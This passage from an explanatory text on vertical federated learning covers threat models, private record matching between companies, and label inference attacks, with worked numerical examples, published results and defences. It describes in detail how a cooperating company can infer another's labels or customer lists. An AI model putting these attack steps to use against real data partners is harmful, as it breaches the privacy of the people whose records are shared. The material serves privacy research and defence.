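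Even the model's purpose can be confidential. Zhao and colleagues point out that the label party has no obligation to say what it is predicting, so a feature party may not know how many classes there are or what they mean. This limits what the feature party can do with anything it infers. But a retailer that supplies data to a bank's lending department can probably guess that the label concerns repayment.

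### Input privacy and output privacy

For input privacy, Jin and colleagues require that no server learn any intermediate value. For output privacy, they require that everything the servers release satisfy differential privacy with respect to each party's dataset.

Most cryptographic protocols for vertical learning work on input privacy, and Liu and colleagues rank them by what remains visible:

| Level | What a party still sees |
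|---|---|
| Basic | The other parties' embeddings or the gradients for its own, record by record |
| Standard | The gradient for its own weights, summed over a batch |
| Enhanced | Only its own trained model, and the predictions it is entitled to |
| Strict | Only the predictions |

Yu and colleagues use a similar ranking and show that attacks remain possible at each level. At the standard level, a feature party can infer labels from its batch gradients. At the enhanced level, it can infer them from its trained bottom model if it has a few labelled examples. At the strict level, predictions can reveal features if the attacker can query the model freely.

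Hiding the computation is not enough, as the first logistic regression example shows. Suppose a perfect protocol tells the bank only the first customer's predicted probability, 0.69. The bank can still recover the retailer's partial score of 1.2 with the subtraction from the previous section. Better encryption cannot prevent this, because the bank uses only its own half of the model and the output it was supposed to receive. At the strict level, the bank cannot read its own weights, so it cannot do this subtraction directly. Liu and colleagues say that complex computations limit the efficiency and scale of protocols at this level.

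Differential privacy does not solve the problem either. It can hide whether a customer's record was used in training, because one record among thousands should barely change the model. But a useful prediction about a customer has to depend on that customer's data, so it can reveal something about that data.

### Why most protocols assume semi-honest parties

Liu and colleagues compare 22 cryptographic protocols for vertical learning, counting variants separately, and list 21 of them as assuming semi-honest parties. One reason is that protection against malicious parties takes more computing and communication. Another is that the participants are established organisations. Jin and colleagues argue that for the companies running the servers in their protocol, the reputational and legal consequences of cheating outweigh the possible gain. They add that replacing the protocol's building blocks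 with versions secure against malicious parties would remove the semi-honest assumption.

Researchers also choose their threat models partly by convention. *VAFL*, published in November 2026, cites earlier vertical studies for its assumption that parties are semi-honest and do not collude. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes four models, in which attackers are semi-honest or malicious and either collude or work alone. *VAFL* assumes the weakest attackers of the four.

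The argument from reputation works only if cheating is likely to be discovered, and encryption hides tampering as well as data. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (2020) describes Pivot, a system for training decision trees. At one step the parties have an encrypted number, say 12, that none of them should learn. Three parties encrypt random numbers, 30, 41 and 17. One party adds all three to the 12, and the group jointly decrypts the total, 100, which reveals nothing about the 12. If the party doing the addition includes only its own 30, the total is 42, and it can subtract 30 to recover the 12. In the basic protocol, the others never check the addition.

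Pivot's extension for malicious parties adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove that it computed something correctly without revealing its data. If a proof fails, the other parties stop the protocol. A valid proof shows that a party used the data it committed to, but that data may have been false from the start. *SoK* (2024), a review of verifiable federated learning between organisations, has a separate category for a "forger", which may invent data but otherwise follows the protocol.

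Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested the reputation argument in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. They showed that a cheating party can interfere with training on secret-shared data that it cannot read. In simulations without the cryptography, the interference could corrupt the model or expose exact training records, with essentially no risk of detection. Rachuri also co-authored the paper by Jin and colleagues, which relies on the reputation argument for its servers.

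A feature party can also behave honestly throughout training and then tamper at prediction time. When Huang and colleagues had such a party alter its data and model, the label party's accuracy fell by 34.49% on average. Existing detection methods caught only 29% of the tampered outputs, and nearly half of their alarms were false.

The proposed audit has the feature party recompute a random sample of its predictions with the help of trusted hardware, so that the label party can compare them with the answers it received. If 5.4% of predictions are false, the chance that 166 random checks miss them all is $0.946^{166}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The audit only checks that the data and model match stored versions, so, like a zero-knowledge proof, it cannot detect that the stored data was forged.

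Reported success rates for manipulation need some caution, because many attacks assume that the feature party knows things it normally would not. Zhao and colleagues reviewed backdoor attacks, in which a feature party trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever it sends a hidden signal. Earlier papers reported near-perfect success, but none of the reviewed attacks remained feasible once Zhao and colleagues ruled out any prior knowledge of the task or its labels. He and Chang (2025) consider some prior knowledge plausible, and in *HASSLE* they assume that the attacker can learn one person's label, for example by colluding with a customer of both companies.

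A bank that catches its partner cheating has few good options. Zhao and colleagues conclude that excluding a suspect is impractical because the companies would typically have to rebuild the whole system.

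## What does matching the parties' records reveal?

Two banks can train a model horizontally without knowing who each other's customers are, but a bank and a retailer training vertically must first find the customers they share and put them in the same order. Yu and colleagues call this extra step entity alignment. If the retailer's list is off by one row, the bank adds one customer's partial score to another's, and the training data becomes useless.

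### Matching with blinded identifiers

Hashing turns each customer's phone number into a random-looking code that the companies could compare, but anyone can hash every possible phone number and look up the codes. Private set intersection prevents this by having each company combine the codes with a secret. *Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that uses elliptic curves, but the same steps work with powers of whole numbers modulo a prime.

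Suppose the bank and the retailer each have four customers and share two of them, Ben and Dan. They work modulo 23. The bank's secret exponent is 3 and the retailer's is 5.

| Customer | Company | Hash $h$ | Bank's blinded value, $h^3$ | Retailer's blinded value, $h^5$ | Doubly blinded value, $h^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bank | 13 | 12 | | 18 |
| Ben | Both | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Cara | Bank | 8 | 6 | | 2 |
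| Dan | Both | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Eve | Retailer | 2 | | 9 | 16 |
| Finn | Retailer | 18 | | 3 | 4 |

1. The retailer sends its blinded values, 13, 2, 9 and 3, to the bank.
2. The bank raises each to the power 3 and returns 12, 8, 16 and 4 in the same order. It also sends its own blinded values in shuffled order: 6, 12, 9 and 4.
3. The retailer raises the bank's four values to the power 5 and gets 2, 18, 8 and 12.
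4. The numbers 12 and 8 appear in both lists. They are first and second in the list that the bank returned, so the retailer knows that they belong to Ben and Dan, and it tells the bank.

The comparison works because the order of the exponents does not matter: $(h^3)^5 = (h^5)^3 = h^{15}$. The retailer cannot tell that the unmatched 2 and 18 belong to Cara and Ana, because it would need the bank's exponent to test a guess. With a modulus of 23 it could try every exponent, but real systems use numbers too large for that.

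The protocol therefore hides the customers whom the companies do not share. It reveals the length of each list and tells each company that Ben and Dan are also the other's customers. Sun, Yang and colleagues point out in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (2021) that a hospital may not disclose who its patients are, and a bank may not disclose who has an account. If a general hospital matches records with a clinic that treats a single disease, the list of shared patients effectively tells the hospital which of its patients have that disease.

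The protocol also accepts whatever lists the companies submit. A retailer could add a thousand strangers' phone numbers to its list and learn which of those people have accounts at the bank, while carrying out every step correctly.

### Overlap sizes and repeated queries

Some protocols hide which customers the parties share and reveal only how many there are, or a total such as the amount they spent. Advertisers use them to count how many people saw an advertisement and then bought the product. A company can still learn whether one person is on the other's list by submitting a list that contains only that person, since the count will be 0 or 1. Some systems don't report small overlaps, but the company can get the same information by submitting two long lists that differ by one person and comparing the counts.

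Grouping people makes the attack more efficient. Jiang, Du and Yan (2023), in *AnonPSI*, give the example of an attacker with eight names and two queries. The first query shows that three of the eight are on the other list. If the second query tests four of them, the attacker learns something definite only when the answer is 0 or 3, because then either the four tested or the four left out are all absent. The expected number of people whose status it learns is

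$$4 \times \frac{5+5}{70} \approx 0.57 .$$

Testing only two people works better. The attacker learns both people's status if both are absent or both are present, which is true of 10 and 3 of the 28 possible pairs, respectively. On average, the attacker learns the status of $2 \times 13/28 \approx 0.93$ people.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of this leak. Its attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average in three realistic scenarios. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, the better attack found 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 queries. That attack relied on people with certain features being more likely to be on the other list.

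These attacks need many queries against a list that stays largely the same. Two companies that match their records once for training reveal one number, but if they rematch every month, they give each other a new number each time, and either can choose which records to submit.

Adding noise to the reported size helps, but repeated queries weaken the protection. Under the simplest accounting rule, keeping a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 over 30 queries requires Laplace noise of scale 30 on every answer, which would swamp a small overlap. Jiang and colleagues found that noise made their attack less efficient, but its guesses became more accurate again with more queries.

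The companies can add the noise themselves by padding their lists with fake identifiers. Fake entries can only increase the count, so the noise cannot be negative, a constraint that *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) addresses. In *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an advertising protocol from TikTok, both companies draw fake identifiers at random from a common set, and the ones they both draw obscure the true size of the overlap. A company that skipped this step would see the exact size, so each must use secure hardware to prove that it ran the right program.

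### Training on everyone with made-up records

Sun and colleagues keep the overlap's members secret by training on the union of the two customer lists. In their protocol, FLORIST, the companies blind and shuffle identifiers in several rounds until both have the same list of codes, one per person on either list. Each company can recognise only its own customers' codes. In the example, the bank sees six codes and recognises four as its own, but can't tell which of those four also belong to the retailer's customers. The size of the overlap still leaks, because 4 + 4 − 6 = 2.

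During training, each company must supply data for every code in a batch, because a gap would reveal who is not its customer. If a code does not belong to one of its customers, the feature party uses the features of a randomly chosen real customer, and the label party assigns the more common label, such as "did not click". These false labels skew the predicted probabilities, so the method corrects for this.

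Made-up records help only if the other party cannot recognise them. Sun and colleagues tested this by running an outlier detector on advertising data in which half the records on one side were made up. They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random made-up record as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored about 0.98 when the feature party sent random noise in place of embeddings, 0.51 on features copied from real customers, and 0.58 on the majority label. A stronger detector might do better.

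The loss in the model's quality, also measured by AUC, depends on how much data is made up. The comparison is with a model that trains only on the records that are real on both sides:

| Share of made-up records at each party | Change in the model's AUC |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.08% |
| 25% | −0.41% |
| 50% | −1.26% |
| 75% | −3.08% |
| 95% | −5.12% |

Training on the union also takes longer. If two companies each have a million customers and 100,000 customers are common to both, the union contains 1.9 million people, 19 times as many as the overlap. Sun and colleagues suggest that the larger party train on a sample of its customers. They designed the majority-label method for tasks with two outcomes, one much rarer than the other.

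This protection covers only training. When the bank wants a prediction for Ana, who is not in the retailer's records, the retailer can decline, which reveals that she is not a customer, or send made-up features, which makes the prediction unreliable.

### Joining the tables in secret-shared form

Another approach gives neither company a list of shared customers. The companies receive secret shares of a joined table with one row for each shared customer, and neither knows which customer each row represents.

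In Bifrost, each company applies its own secret shuffle to both lists of blinded identifiers, so neither knows the final order of either list. Suppose the bank's list is shuffled to Dan, Ana, Ben, Cara and the retailer's to Finn, Ben, Dan, Eve. Both companies learn only that position 1 of the bank's list matches position 3 of the retailer's, and that position 3 of the bank's list matches position 2 of the retailer's. Another protocol shuffles the feature columns in the same way and splits every value into shares. Each company then keeps its shares of the matching rows and discards the rest.

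Older protocols of this type leave dummy rows in the joined table, which hides the size of the overlap. *IDCloak* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that these rows can triple training time and communication. Bifrost removes them, so both companies learn the overlap size. iPrivJoin, an earlier protocol that also removes the dummy rows, took almost 54 hours and sent 774 GB to join 100 GB of data over a wide-area network. On various datasets, Bifrost was 2.5 to 22 times as fast as iPrivJoin and sent 84% to 89% less data, which brought its total communication to about the size of the input.

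Bifrost and iPrivJoin work only for two parties. With more parties, some may collude. An earlier protocol for larger groups, Peafowl, relies on an outside server not colluding with any participant. IDCloak needs no such server and keeps the shared identifiers secret even if all parties but one collude. It was tested with two to six parties, and with two it was 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as iPrivJoin.

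All these protocols assume semi-honest parties. They also require the companies to train on secret shares, because neither company has a readable table of the customers they have in common to run a bottom model on.

### Protecting the smaller company

Matching may matter much more to one side than to the other. Almost everyone uses the largest internet platforms, so learning that somebody is a customer of one reveals little. A small lender's customer list is more sensitive, and its customers may be targets for the larger company's advertising. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Asymmetrical Vertical Federated Learning*, designed a protocol that tells only the smaller company who the shared customers are. The larger one receives a padded list that also contains some of its other customers. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the padding:

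$$\frac{\text{size of padded list}}{\text{size of overlap}} = \left(\frac{\text{size of larger company's list}}{\text{size of overlap}}\right)^{\lambda} .$$

If the platform has a million customers and shares 10,000 with the lender, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a ratio of 10, so the padded list has 100,000 names and a random name on it has a one in ten chance of being the lender's customer. The platform sees the exact overlap when $\lambda = 0$ and learns nothing when $\lambda = 1$, because the list then contains all its customers.

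The lender, which has the labels, computes the residuals and sends them to the platform encrypted, with an encrypted zero for every padded name. Paillier encryption is randomised, so the platform can't tell an encrypted zero from any other ciphertext. The zeros add nothing to the platform's encrypted gradient, so the model is the same as without padding. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 shared images out of 60,000, the training curves were almost identical for five values of $\lambda$.

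Liu, Zhang and Wang report no running times, but the number of encrypted residuals grows with the length of the padded list, so a ratio of 10 requires ten times as many encryptions and multiplications.

The larger company also gives up some privacy. In the published algorithm, the lender learns every name on the padded list, and in each training step the platform sends it an unencrypted partial score for each name. In the example, the lender would receive scores for 90,000 people who are not its customers. The paper argues that large companies care little about keeping their customer lists private, but that argument does not apply to the scores.

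### Identifiers that do not match exactly

Blinding lets the parties check only whether two identifiers are equal. "Ben Smith" and "Ben Smyth" have unrelated hashes, so a single spelling mistake prevents a match. Matching can also fail because people register with different email addresses and phone numbers at different companies.

The advertising industry handles this with waterfall matching, which Du and colleagues turn into a private protocol. The companies rank their identifiers by reliability, match on the most reliable one, remove the matched records, and repeat with the next. Each record therefore has at most one match. Suppose Ben has one account with the retailer under his email address and another under his phone number, while the bank has both details in a single record. The email account matches first, which removes the bank's record and leaves the phone account unmatched. This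 is fine for counting buyers, but a model trained on the result would miss the purchases Ben made through his phone account.

Running an ordinary matching protocol separately for each identifier reveals more than the final match. A company could learn that a record matched on both email and phone, or that one person has several accounts. One published protocol for several identifiers reveals the overlap size for every combination of them, or 15 sizes for four identifiers. When Du and colleagues attacked it on data with four identifiers, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 6.6%.

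Their own protocol changes the secret key between identifiers, so the companies cannot link one round's matches to another's. It processed two million records with three identifiers in about two minutes over a 100-megabit connection. Its basic version computes a sum for advertising, and a variant produces secret shares for other computations.

Some tasks have no reliable identifier, so the parties can at best find several similar records. The Federated Transformer, which Jin and colleagues discuss, is a model for this fuzzy kind of vertical learning, where one record can link to many at another party. The parties add noise to their embeddings and combine them with secure multiparty computation. Jin and colleagues consider the model a restricted case because its privacy analysis benefits from choosing randomly among the linked records, which one-to-one matching does not allow.

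### Guarantees that begin after matching

Most research on vertical learning assumes that the parties already hold the same records, according to the review by Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik. *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning* (2024), for instance, describes a bank and a hospital that train a logistic regression together. It acknowledges that their clients differ but assumes that they have already found the ones they share. If they used ordinary private set intersection to do so, the bank knows which of its clients are the hospital's patients before encrypted training begins.

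Jin and colleagues likewise treat matching as "orthogonal" to their protocol and suggest private set intersection for it. Their differential privacy guarantee covers only what the servers release, not what the companies learn from matching. The shared record order also weakens that guarantee, because part of the usual privacy accounting depends on keeping each batch's members secret.

A more private matching step would also change the training. Jin and colleagues avoid much of the overhead of secure computation by letting each company run its bottom model unencrypted on its own records. A company can do that only if it knows which of its records to use, and a secret-shared join hides this. Training on the union would keep the local computation, but the companies would have to process the extra records.

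## How can a party without labels work them out?

Once two companies have matched their records and started training, the feature party can try to work out the labels from its own half of the model and the messages it receives. This is called label inference.

### The sign of one customer's gradient

In logistic regression, a negative residual means the label is 1, and a positive residual means it is 0. The retailer that received 0.69 and −0.60 in the first worked example could immediately tell that the labels were 0 and 1.

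The same rule holds for more than two classes. The model gives each class $j$ a score $h_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $S_j = e^{h_j} / \sum_v e^{h_v}$. The error is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} S_j & \text{if } j \text{ is a wrong class} \\ S_j - 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is the true class.} \end{cases}$$

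Suppose a bank sorts borrowers into "paid on time", "paid late" and "defaulted", and the model gives one borrower probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If that borrower paid late, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Whatever the model predicts, only the true class has a negative entry.

*Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, traces this rule to a 2020 paper on recovering data from shared gradients. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), Fu, Zhang and colleagues used the rule to attack vertical training and correctly inferred every training label on all six of their datasets, one of which has 100 classes. The attack works if the label party adds up the parties' scores, because the returned gradient then has one entry per class. It can infer labels only for training records, because a prediction produces no gradient.

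### Size and direction behind a top model

If the label party runs trainable layers of its own, the feature party receives one entry for each number in its embedding, and no entry stands for a class. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, showed that these gradients still reveal the labels in many two-class tasks. Their example is an advertising platform that does not know which viewers went on to buy. For a viewer with embedding $z$, the platform receives

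$$g = (p - y)\, \nabla h(z) ,$$

where $h$ is the score that the top model computes from the embedding.

Suppose 5% of viewers buy, and early in training the model predicts 0.05 for everybody. A buyer's residual is −0.95 and a non-buyer's is 0.05. The vectors $\nabla h(z)$ have similar lengths in both groups, so the buyers' gradients are about 19 times as long. The gap narrows as the model learns, but it tends to persist. Uninterested people never buy and interested people buy only some of the time, so the model's predictions usually remain further off for buyers. On advertising data from Criteo, ranking viewers by gradient length identified buyers with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing) at every checkpoint in the first 500 training steps.

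The direction of the gradient reveals even more. Suppose $\nabla h(z)$ is (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) for three viewers, and their residuals are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.9. The platform receives (0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.9, −1.8). The first two vectors point in roughly the same direction and the third points the opposite way, because a negative residual flips the whole vector. With common activation functions, all the $\nabla h(z)$ vectors lie within 90 degrees of one another, so the flip is easy to see. A platform that knows only that buyers are a minority can label the smaller group as buyers. Li and colleagues tested an easier version, in which the attacker knows one buyer's gradient, and the attack's AUC was 1 at the same checkpoints.

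### Completing a trained bottom model

The feature party can also infer labels without the gradients, using what its bottom model has learned in joint training. Fu and colleagues added a few new layers on top of a trained bottom model and trained the combined model on a small number of records whose labels the attacker knew. They suggest that a company could buy such labels from its employees. The attacker can also use its many unlabelled records by having the model assign them provisional labels and then training on those.

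Fu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with the attacker holding half of every picture. With 40 known labels among 50,000 training pictures, the attack correctly inferred 80.2% of the training labels. The same procedure with an untrained bottom model reached 17.0%, so most of the attack's accuracy came from the joint training. With ten known labels, the attack inferred 65.5%.

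The completed model also works on people outside the training data, as long as the attacker has their features. It labelled 63.0% of new photographs correctly. On Criteo's data it reached 67.9% with 100 known labels, compared with 71.3% for the full joint model.

A party that deviates from the protocol can infer the labels more accurately. Fu and colleagues wrote a training routine that enlarges the update to each of the attacker's weights while successive updates point the same way, and shrinks it when they reverse. This makes the top model rely more on the attacker's embeddings. On CIFAR-10 it raised the attack's accuracy to 84.8%, while the joint model's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%, a drop the label party could easily miss.

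Spreading the features over more parties weakens the attack. The attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to 0.64 on images of breast tissue divided among ten parties. When the attacker secretly added two features that other parties also held, the score rose to 0.76.

Encrypting the messages does not prevent model completion if each party can still read its own weights.

### Solving for the labels in an encrypted batch

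Encryption hides each customer's gradient. In protocols like the one for linear regression described earlier, the retailer computes on encrypted residuals and sees only the gradient for its own weights, summed over a batch. But Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* that this sum can be enough to recover every label.

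They look at the last layer of the feature party's bottom model, which turns $M$ numbers per record into one score per class. For a batch of $B$ records and $C$ classes, the gradient of that layer's weights is

$$Q = U A .$$

Here $Q$ is the decrypted gradient, a table with $C$ rows and $M$ columns. $U$ has one column per record and contains the per-record gradients that the encryption was meant to hide. $A$ has one row per record and contains the inputs to the last layer, which the feature party computed itself. The party therefore knows $Q$ and $A$ and can solve for $U$. Each class gives $M$ equations in $B$ unknowns, and they have exactly one solution if

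$$B \le \operatorname{rank}(A) \le M .$$

The rank of $A$ is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. The condition therefore requires that the batch be no larger than $M$ and that no record's row be a linear combination of the other rows. When the condition holds, the signs in $U$ give the labels.

Suppose a retailer has three features and a batch of two customers, with feature values (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The model is logistic regression, so each customer has one residual, $u_1$ or $u_2$. The protocol returns the summed gradient (−0.4, 0.7, −0.1). The retailer writes down one equation per feature:

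$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= -0.4 \\ u_2 &= 0.7 \\ 2u_1 + u_2 &= -0.1 \end{aligned}$$

The residuals are −0.4 and 0.7, which also satisfy the third equation, so the first customer's label is 1 and the second's is 0. If the protocol returns an average instead of a sum, the retailer first multiplies it by the batch size.

A larger batch has more unknowns than equations, but the retailer needs only the signs of the residuals. Suppose it has one feature, with values 1 and 3 for the two customers, and the summed gradient is 2.4. Then $u_1 + 3u_2 = 2.4$, which has many solutions. But every residual lies between −1 and 1, so $u_2$ must be at least $(2.4 - 1)/3 \approx 0.47$. Because $u_2$ is positive, the second customer's label is 0, while the first customer's remains unknown.

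For such batches, Liu, Zou and colleagues search for labels that fit. The attacker guesses each record's label and the other party's scores, computes the gradient that these guesses would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the real one. This took no labelled examples and gave the following accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes:

| Records in the batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
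|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

The tests used a model that only adds up the parties' scores. With a trainable top model, the same equations would still recover each record's gradient, but its signs would no longer identify the class, so the attacker would have to use its size and direction instead. The survey *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* also describes a 2022 attack on logistic regression that solves for the residuals from decrypted gradients in the same way.

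### Why a batch average protects less here

In horizontal learning, a server that sees a client's batch gradient knows neither the residuals nor the features, so it has to work out both $U$ and $A$. Researchers showed in 2019, as Li and colleagues recount, that a server can sometimes recover a client's records and labels by adjusting made-up data until the data's gradient matches the client's. The matching attack by Liu, Zou and colleagues adapts that method. Horizontal systems defend against the original attack with secure aggregation, which mixes each client's gradient with many others.

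A feature party already has half of what it needs to work out the labels, because $A$ is its own data. To train, it also needs the gradient for its own weights, and no other party has a gradient for the same weights that a protocol could mix in. A batch average is safe when it combines many unknowns, but here the attacker knows everything in it except the labels' effect.

An attacker that knows the labels can also change them without decrypting anything. The encrypted gradient for a record contains $S_j - 1$ for the true class and $S_j$ for the others. Paillier encryption allows addition on encrypted values, so the attacker can add 1 to the true class's entry, subtract 1 from another's, and train its bottom model as if the record belonged to that other class.

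### Do these attacks depend on easy labels?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that some of the published success of these attacks is misleading. Attacks that complete a bottom model or cluster its embeddings assume that a trained bottom model has learned the labels. In their measurements, the output of the top model's most informative layer carried 13 to 307 times as much information about the labels as that of the bottom model's. They conclude that bottom models mainly extract features and that the top model links those features to labels. An attack on the embeddings then succeeds when the labels happen to match visible groups in the features, as they do in pictures of handwritten digits.

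To test this, they kept the data and changed the labels. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, one new task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Guessing is right 10% of the time with ten digits and 50% of the time with two classes, so they divided each accuracy on the new task by that task's guessing rate and multiplied it by the old task's guessing rate. On this scale, the clustering attack's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 17.0%, and model completion's fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

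The scale exaggerates the fall, because a perfect attack on the odd-even task would score only 20%. In ordinary accuracy, the two attacks were right 85.0% and 93.3% of the time, about as often as on the original digits. The other datasets give better support. On photographs of house numbers, clustering scored 20.5% on the original task and 9.6% on the last new one, slightly worse than guessing. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes became five, model completion fell only from 3.0 to 2.4 times the guessing rate. The model in this test was also split five layers from the end, where both attacks were weakest in the paper's other measurements.

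The critique does not apply equally to every attack:

| Attack | What it depends on | What the 2026 critique found |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a record's gradient | Readable gradients with one entry per class | Almost no effect from changing the task |
| Size and direction | Two classes, usually one of them rare | Did not test these on unbalanced two-class data |
| Clustering embeddings | Labels that match groups in the features | Large falls, sometimes to guessing |
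| Model completion | A useful bottom model and a few known labels | Falls of varying size |
| Batch gradient | The attacker's own inputs and the decrypted sum | Did not test it |

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tried grouping gradients by similarity, which worked poorly even on handwritten digits. Fu and colleagues ran the sign attack successfully with 100 classes, though Liu, Xu and colleagues describe it as generally restricted to two. The batch-gradient result follows from algebra, so it holds whether or not the labels are related to the features.

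Another paper from March 2026 claims a wider reach for label inference. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, describe an attack that needs no labelled examples and works on logistic regression and neural networks, with or without a trainable top model. LEA stands for label enumeration attack, and it has four steps:

1. The attacker sorts its own records into as many clusters as there are classes.
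2. It lists every way of assigning the class names to the clusters.
3. For each assignment, it trains a copy of its model for one round and records the gradient.
4. It keeps the assignment whose gradient points most nearly in the same direction as the one from the real joint training.

With two classes, there are two ways to assign labels to clusters. On breast cancer data, with logistic regression and no top model, the correct assignment gave a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the real one, and the wrong assignment gave −0.438, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, so the attack matches two clusters at a time. This takes 90 + 56 + 30 + 12 + 2 = 190 trial models and about 82 minutes, compared with an estimated three years to try every assignment.

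The attack correctly inferred 94.0% of the labels for images of the ten handwritten digits without a trainable top model and 82.8% with one. On the breast cancer data, its accuracy was 91.5% to 96.5%. The loan results, 81.2% to 94.0%, are less convincing because one label was ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the common label would be right about 91% of the time.

The attack applies to more kinds of model, but it depends on the match between features and labels that Liu, Xu and colleagues question. Jiang, Fu and colleagues say that clustering quality decides the outcome. When the attacker had only one feature of the loan data, its clusters were 48.7% accurate and its labels 50.8%. The tests on handwritten digits used the digit itself as the label. If the label were instead whether the digit is odd or even, two clusters would not normally separate the classes. If the top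 model is trainable, the attack also requires that model's starting weights to be positive, which the label party can avoid. The paper reports large gains over model completion, but in that comparison model completion had no labelled examples and could only guess.

### What the defences cost

Liu, Zou and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the attack's accuracy, then the joint model's. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

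| Defence | Sign attack | Batch-gradient attack, 2,048 records | Model completion, 40 known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 83.1% | 89.3% / 81.5% | 69.8% / 81.1% |
| Noise on gradients | 49.1% / 83.2% | 14.4% / 46.9% | 30.6% / 51.7% |
| Sparsification: send only the largest tenth of the entries | 0.6% / 10.0% | 87.4% / 18.2% | 37.0% / 54.3% |
| Rounding entries to a few levels | 94.0% / 74.7% | 89.0% / 71.1% | 25.2% / 67.1% |
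| Label disguise | 0.1% / 81.8% | 26.3% / 80.6% | 66.1% / 80.1% |
| Label disguise and rounding | 0.0% / 81.0% | 6.0% / 74.3% | 31.7% / 79.3% |

Noise and sparsification come from horizontal learning, where a model can stay accurate even if the parties share only a tenth of their gradient values. In vertical learning, as Fu and colleagues explain, the feature party computes the updates for its entire bottom model from the returned gradient, so an error in a few entries spreads to all its weights. A horizontal method that sends only the sign of each entry usually kept a vertical model from learning. Fu and colleagues therefore tried rounding, which preserves some of each entry's size, but it also preserves most of the signs and so does little against the attacks that rely on them.

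Label disguise changes the labels before training. The label party trains two small networks, one that turns each true label into a mixture and one that turns the mixture back. For example, "dog" might become half dog and half cat. The parties train the joint model on the mixtures, and the label party decodes its predictions. Label disguise lowers accuracy by about one percentage point and nearly defeats the sign attack. It does little against model completion, because an attacker with a few true labels can learn how the mixtures correspond to them.

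Jiang, Fu and colleagues propose a simpler defense against their own attack, in which the label party swaps the class names according to a secret table. The attacker can still group the examples by class but can't tell which class each group is. The defense fails if the attacker knows a few labels, or if one class is so much larger than the other that its size identifies it. Ordinary noise and sparsification barely helped against this attack, since the correct label assignment usually remained the closest match.

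For two-class tasks, *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) converts the labels into a larger number of classes and makes all gradients the same length, so their length no longer reveals the label. Li and colleagues instead add noise where it hides the labels best. One of their methods adds noise along each gradient's own direction until every gradient has the same expected squared length as the longest in the batch. In the advertising example, a non-buyer's gradient of length 0.05 has to match a buyer's 0.95, so the noise is about 19 times as large as the gradient. The noisy gradient points the opposite way 48% of the time but is correct on average, so training can still make progress.

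Their other method, Marvell, calculates how to distribute a given amount of noise so that the two classes are hardest to tell apart. On skin cancer images, it reduced the AUC of the direction attack to about 0.6, while even large amounts of noise spread evenly in all directions left the AUC above 0.9. Marvell works only for two classes. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that raising its noise level made little difference to their batch attack. Neither method gives the formal guarantee of differential privacy.

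Several defences together work better than one. *LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines softened labels, substitute gradients that resemble the real ones, and a filter that discards unusually large gradients. Across six datasets, attacks that had succeeded 70% to 80% of the time became 30 to 60 percentage points less accurate, while the model's accuracy fell by less than 5%. On CIFAR-10 the attack was still right 27% of the time, nearly three times the rate expected from guessing. With substitute gradients alone it was right 29% of the time, so the other two defences added little there.

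Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend a change that adds no noise: move the cut layer, where the bottom models end and the top model begins, closer to the raw features. The label party then runs more of the network, and the feature party's share carries less information about the labels. Moving the cut by three layers had these effects on the two attacks:

| Dataset | Clustering: before | Clustering: after | Completion: before | Completion: after |
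|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| House numbers | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy stayed the same or rose, by at most 1.2 percentage points after the full three-layer move. The model completion attack still did far better than guessing on every dataset, so the change weakens it without stopping it. The change also shifts some of the risk to the feature party. A shorter bottom model transforms its inputs less, so the embeddings stay closer to the raw features, and the paper warns that moving the cut too far may help the label party reconstruct those features.

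## How can one party work out another's features?

The label party is better placed than any feature party to work out another party's features. Prediction is the hardest stage to protect because the label party must receive the result, even if encryption hides everything else.

### Solving a prediction for the features

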